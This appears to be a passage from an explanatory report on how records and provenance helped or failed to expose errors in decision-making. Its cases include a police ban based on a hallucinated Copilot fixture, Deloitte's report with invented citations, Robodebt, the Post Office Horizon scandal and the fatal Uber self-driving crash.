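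Because the notes were missing, the inspectors relied on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, including interviews with the Dutch commanders. They learned a good deal about events in Amsterdam but much less about the conversation on 1 October. The police report claimed that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but according to the Dutch police and official Dutch reports, somebody apparently from a pro-Palestinian group threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police, but could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said.

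The advisory group's own meetings were much easier to reconstruct because recordings existed. The minutes for 7 October contain the phrase "in absence of intelligence", which MPs took as an admission that the police had no intelligence to support a ban. Guildford replied that the full sentence was about Aston Villa's supporters. The minutes alone could not have settled which reading was right. The recording also let Cooke establish that the oral briefing that day was broadly accurate but that the gold commander's letter three days later was not.

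The IOPC (2026), which investigates police conduct, announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. By then its team had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigators had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. They described the 24 October report as underpinning the ban, but the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep the ban.

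The inspectorate published its full report in September. It wants members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI tools and have people verify the output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A declaration would have shown whether AI was used, which the force twice got wrong. Removing the match would still have required somebody to look up the fixture.

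### Invented references in a consultant's report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system used for welfare penalties. After the department accepted and published the final report, dated 4 July 2025, a journalist wrote to ask about its footnotes.

The correspondence is in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. In the email of 22 August, the journalist passed on an academic's finding that the report cited works that did not exist. Fortune (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. Two of these works were attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had not written them.

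A second query five days later raised more serious errors. The report attributed a two-sentence quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order contained neither those paragraphs nor the quotation. The report also misspelled the judge's name, and in three places its citation led to an unrelated migration case.

An email of 1 July in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* shows that officials had already gone through the footnotes once and listed broken links in 11 of them, under the heading of formatting. In hindsight the broken links look like a missed warning, though probably a weak one. If the numbering had not changed, the department marked several of those footnotes as accurate when it later checked the references one by one. One of the nonexistent books was cited without a link, so a link checker would have missed it.

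Outsiders can only partly verify the later check, in which officials marked each reference "Accurate" or "Review required". The references marked accurate include citations to Deloitte's interview records, with a note that these are on file and not public. An outsider can confirm that a book is missing from a library catalogue, but not that an interview record such as "MR18" supports the sentence that cites it.

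### When Deloitte disclosed its use of AI

The employment department had allowed Deloitte to use particular AI tools to help analyze computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff had also used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It added that the employment department knew the cause.

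The employment department disputed this. In a letter on 9 September, it wrote that Deloitte had apologized for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. It asked for the last instalment of the fee back, A$97,587.11, and noted Deloitte's admission that staff had broken the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI. According to the Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Finance Department later told senators that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22 percent. The Greens, a political party, were campaigning on the issue, but the sum matches the employment department's letter.

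The department released a corrected report on 3 October. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, reviewers checked the citations by hand this time. Deloitte sent the department copies with every change marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution", while the public version carried a note that it replaced the earlier one. Deloitte's list of changes included adding the *agreed* use of AI on code to the methodology, but no similar addition about the use of AI on citations, which had caused the problem.

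Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, but then the footnotes misrepresented what the findings were based on. If the findings did rely on the invented works, they lost some of their support. In either case the record lacked fidelity, and correcting the references afterwards can't show which sources the consultants had read when they reached their conclusions.

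The released letters don't include the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether an error, such as a misspelled name, came from a model or a person.

### Robodebt and the advice that stayed in draft

The court order that Deloitte misquoted came from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a challenge to a debt under the Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government compared the fortnightly earnings that welfare recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. If a recipient supplied no further evidence, the scheme could spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

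A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would assign them A$1,000 of income in fortnights when they earned nothing, and could produce a debt they did not owe. A perfect trace of the data would show the tax figure, the division by 26 and the result, but no sign of an error, because the fault was in the rule.

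The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind was inconsistent with the law. A briefing to the responsible minister in early 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet indicated that it would not and did not explain the averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the practice was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

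The warning existed in writing, but the decision-makers either did not receive it or received a document that contradicted it. The Commission could compel witnesses and obtain emails and successive drafts, so it could trace the warning to the point where it disappeared. It had more difficulty establishing who knew what, because the witnesses' recollections often conflicted. An ordinary office archive would have kept all these papers, so a better archive would have been less useful than a rule requiring the Cabinet proposal to attach any contrary legal advice, including drafts.

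### What Horizon's audit data could not show

The UK Post Office used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches from around 2000. When the software showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally treated the subpostmaster who ran the branch as responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

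Fujitsu kept a tamper-protected archive of transactions, and the Post Office could request extracts from it. Like a hash chain, the archive's protections covered whatever the system had written, including the effects of bugs. In 2013 a Post Office employee examined a disputed payment at a branch in Lepton, in Yorkshire. Horizon had reversed the payment automatically, but the standard extract did not make this clear. A reader could have thought the subpostmaster had reversed it, which in PROV's terms would associate the activity with the wrong agent.

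Remote access was the other gap in the records. The Post Office had long denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts from outside without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The High Court found that Fujitsu staff could, and that in the older version of Horizon, a transaction they inserted could look as though it came from the branch. Logs for the staff with the widest access began only in 2009, and until 2015 those logs recorded when staff logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The records therefore could not show whether a particular shortfall came from remote access.

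Experts in the case learned more from the fault reports and log of known errors that Fujitsu's engineers had kept to help them repair the system. These records described bugs that the transaction archive did not identify. They were some of the most useful evidence, and the engineers had written them for colleagues, with no reason to defend a prosecution. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the error log. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticized the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

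### A decision that the records did explain

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The records were good enough for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its investigation in 2019, to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail.

The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. When it recognized an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as designed. A camera inside the car showed that the safety operator was looking down until about a second before the crash, and records from the streaming service Hulu showed that a program had been playing on the operator's phone.

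Several things made this reconstruction possible. The log contained the software's intermediate results, so investigators did not have to infer them from the outcome. A camera recorded the operator, who was meant to supervise the car. An outside company held a record that neither Uber nor the operator controlled. The NTSB had the legal authority and expertise to obtain and interpret these records. It also examined Uber's safety procedures, which could not have been reconstructed from the car's logs.

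The housing office could copy only part of it. The car's decision took seconds and was made almost entirely in software, while the police decision took six weeks of meetings, letters and conversations. A camera pointed at the manager would probably have shown that the file stayed closed, but few offices would accept one, and staff would have good reason to object.

### Which record would have exposed which fault

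The table assumes that somebody keeps each type of record honestly and that it covers the tools and people involved.

| Fault | PROV graph | Decision record | Independent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police cite a match that never took place | Shows that the claim came from Copilot | Helps only if somebody checks the cited fixture | Shows the search, but not that its result was false |
| Nobody can establish what the Dutch police said | Shows that the email came from notes that are missing | States what the police believed they had heard | Yes, if it is a recording of the meeting |
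| Deloitte cites works that do not exist | Shows which tool completed the citation | Names a source that a reader can look up | Shows the undisclosed use of AI |
| The warning about Robodebt disappears | Shows which version dropped it, but not why | Yes, if it must include contrary advice | Preserves the advice without putting it before Cabinet |
| Remote changes to Horizon look like a branch's own | Repeats the mistake if it takes the user's name from Horizon | No, since the Post Office did not know who made the change | Yes, if it records each change and who made it |

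The assumption about coverage is the weakest part, because the police employee and the consultants used AI in ways their employer or client had not approved.

No type of record in the table would have shown how much the invented match influenced the commanders, or what each official understood when the legal warning dropped out of the Robodebt proposal. People exposed the match and the books by checking football history and asking the supposed author. These checks take little effort, and an organization can make them before it decides, even without a provenance system. Provenance helps by showing which statements most need checking, such as unconfirmed statements from a chatbot.

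These cases can't show how often records fail. Parliament, courts and commissions investigated them because something had gone badly wrong, and many organizations with equally poor records have never faced an inquiry. The selection also favors errors that outsiders can check. They can check whether a fixture took place, but a chatbot's claim that "local feeling is running high" might have passed through the same meetings without anyone tracing it. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, the MP David Reed said that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a public body had used an AI hallucination to make a decision, but earlier cases may have gone unnoticed.
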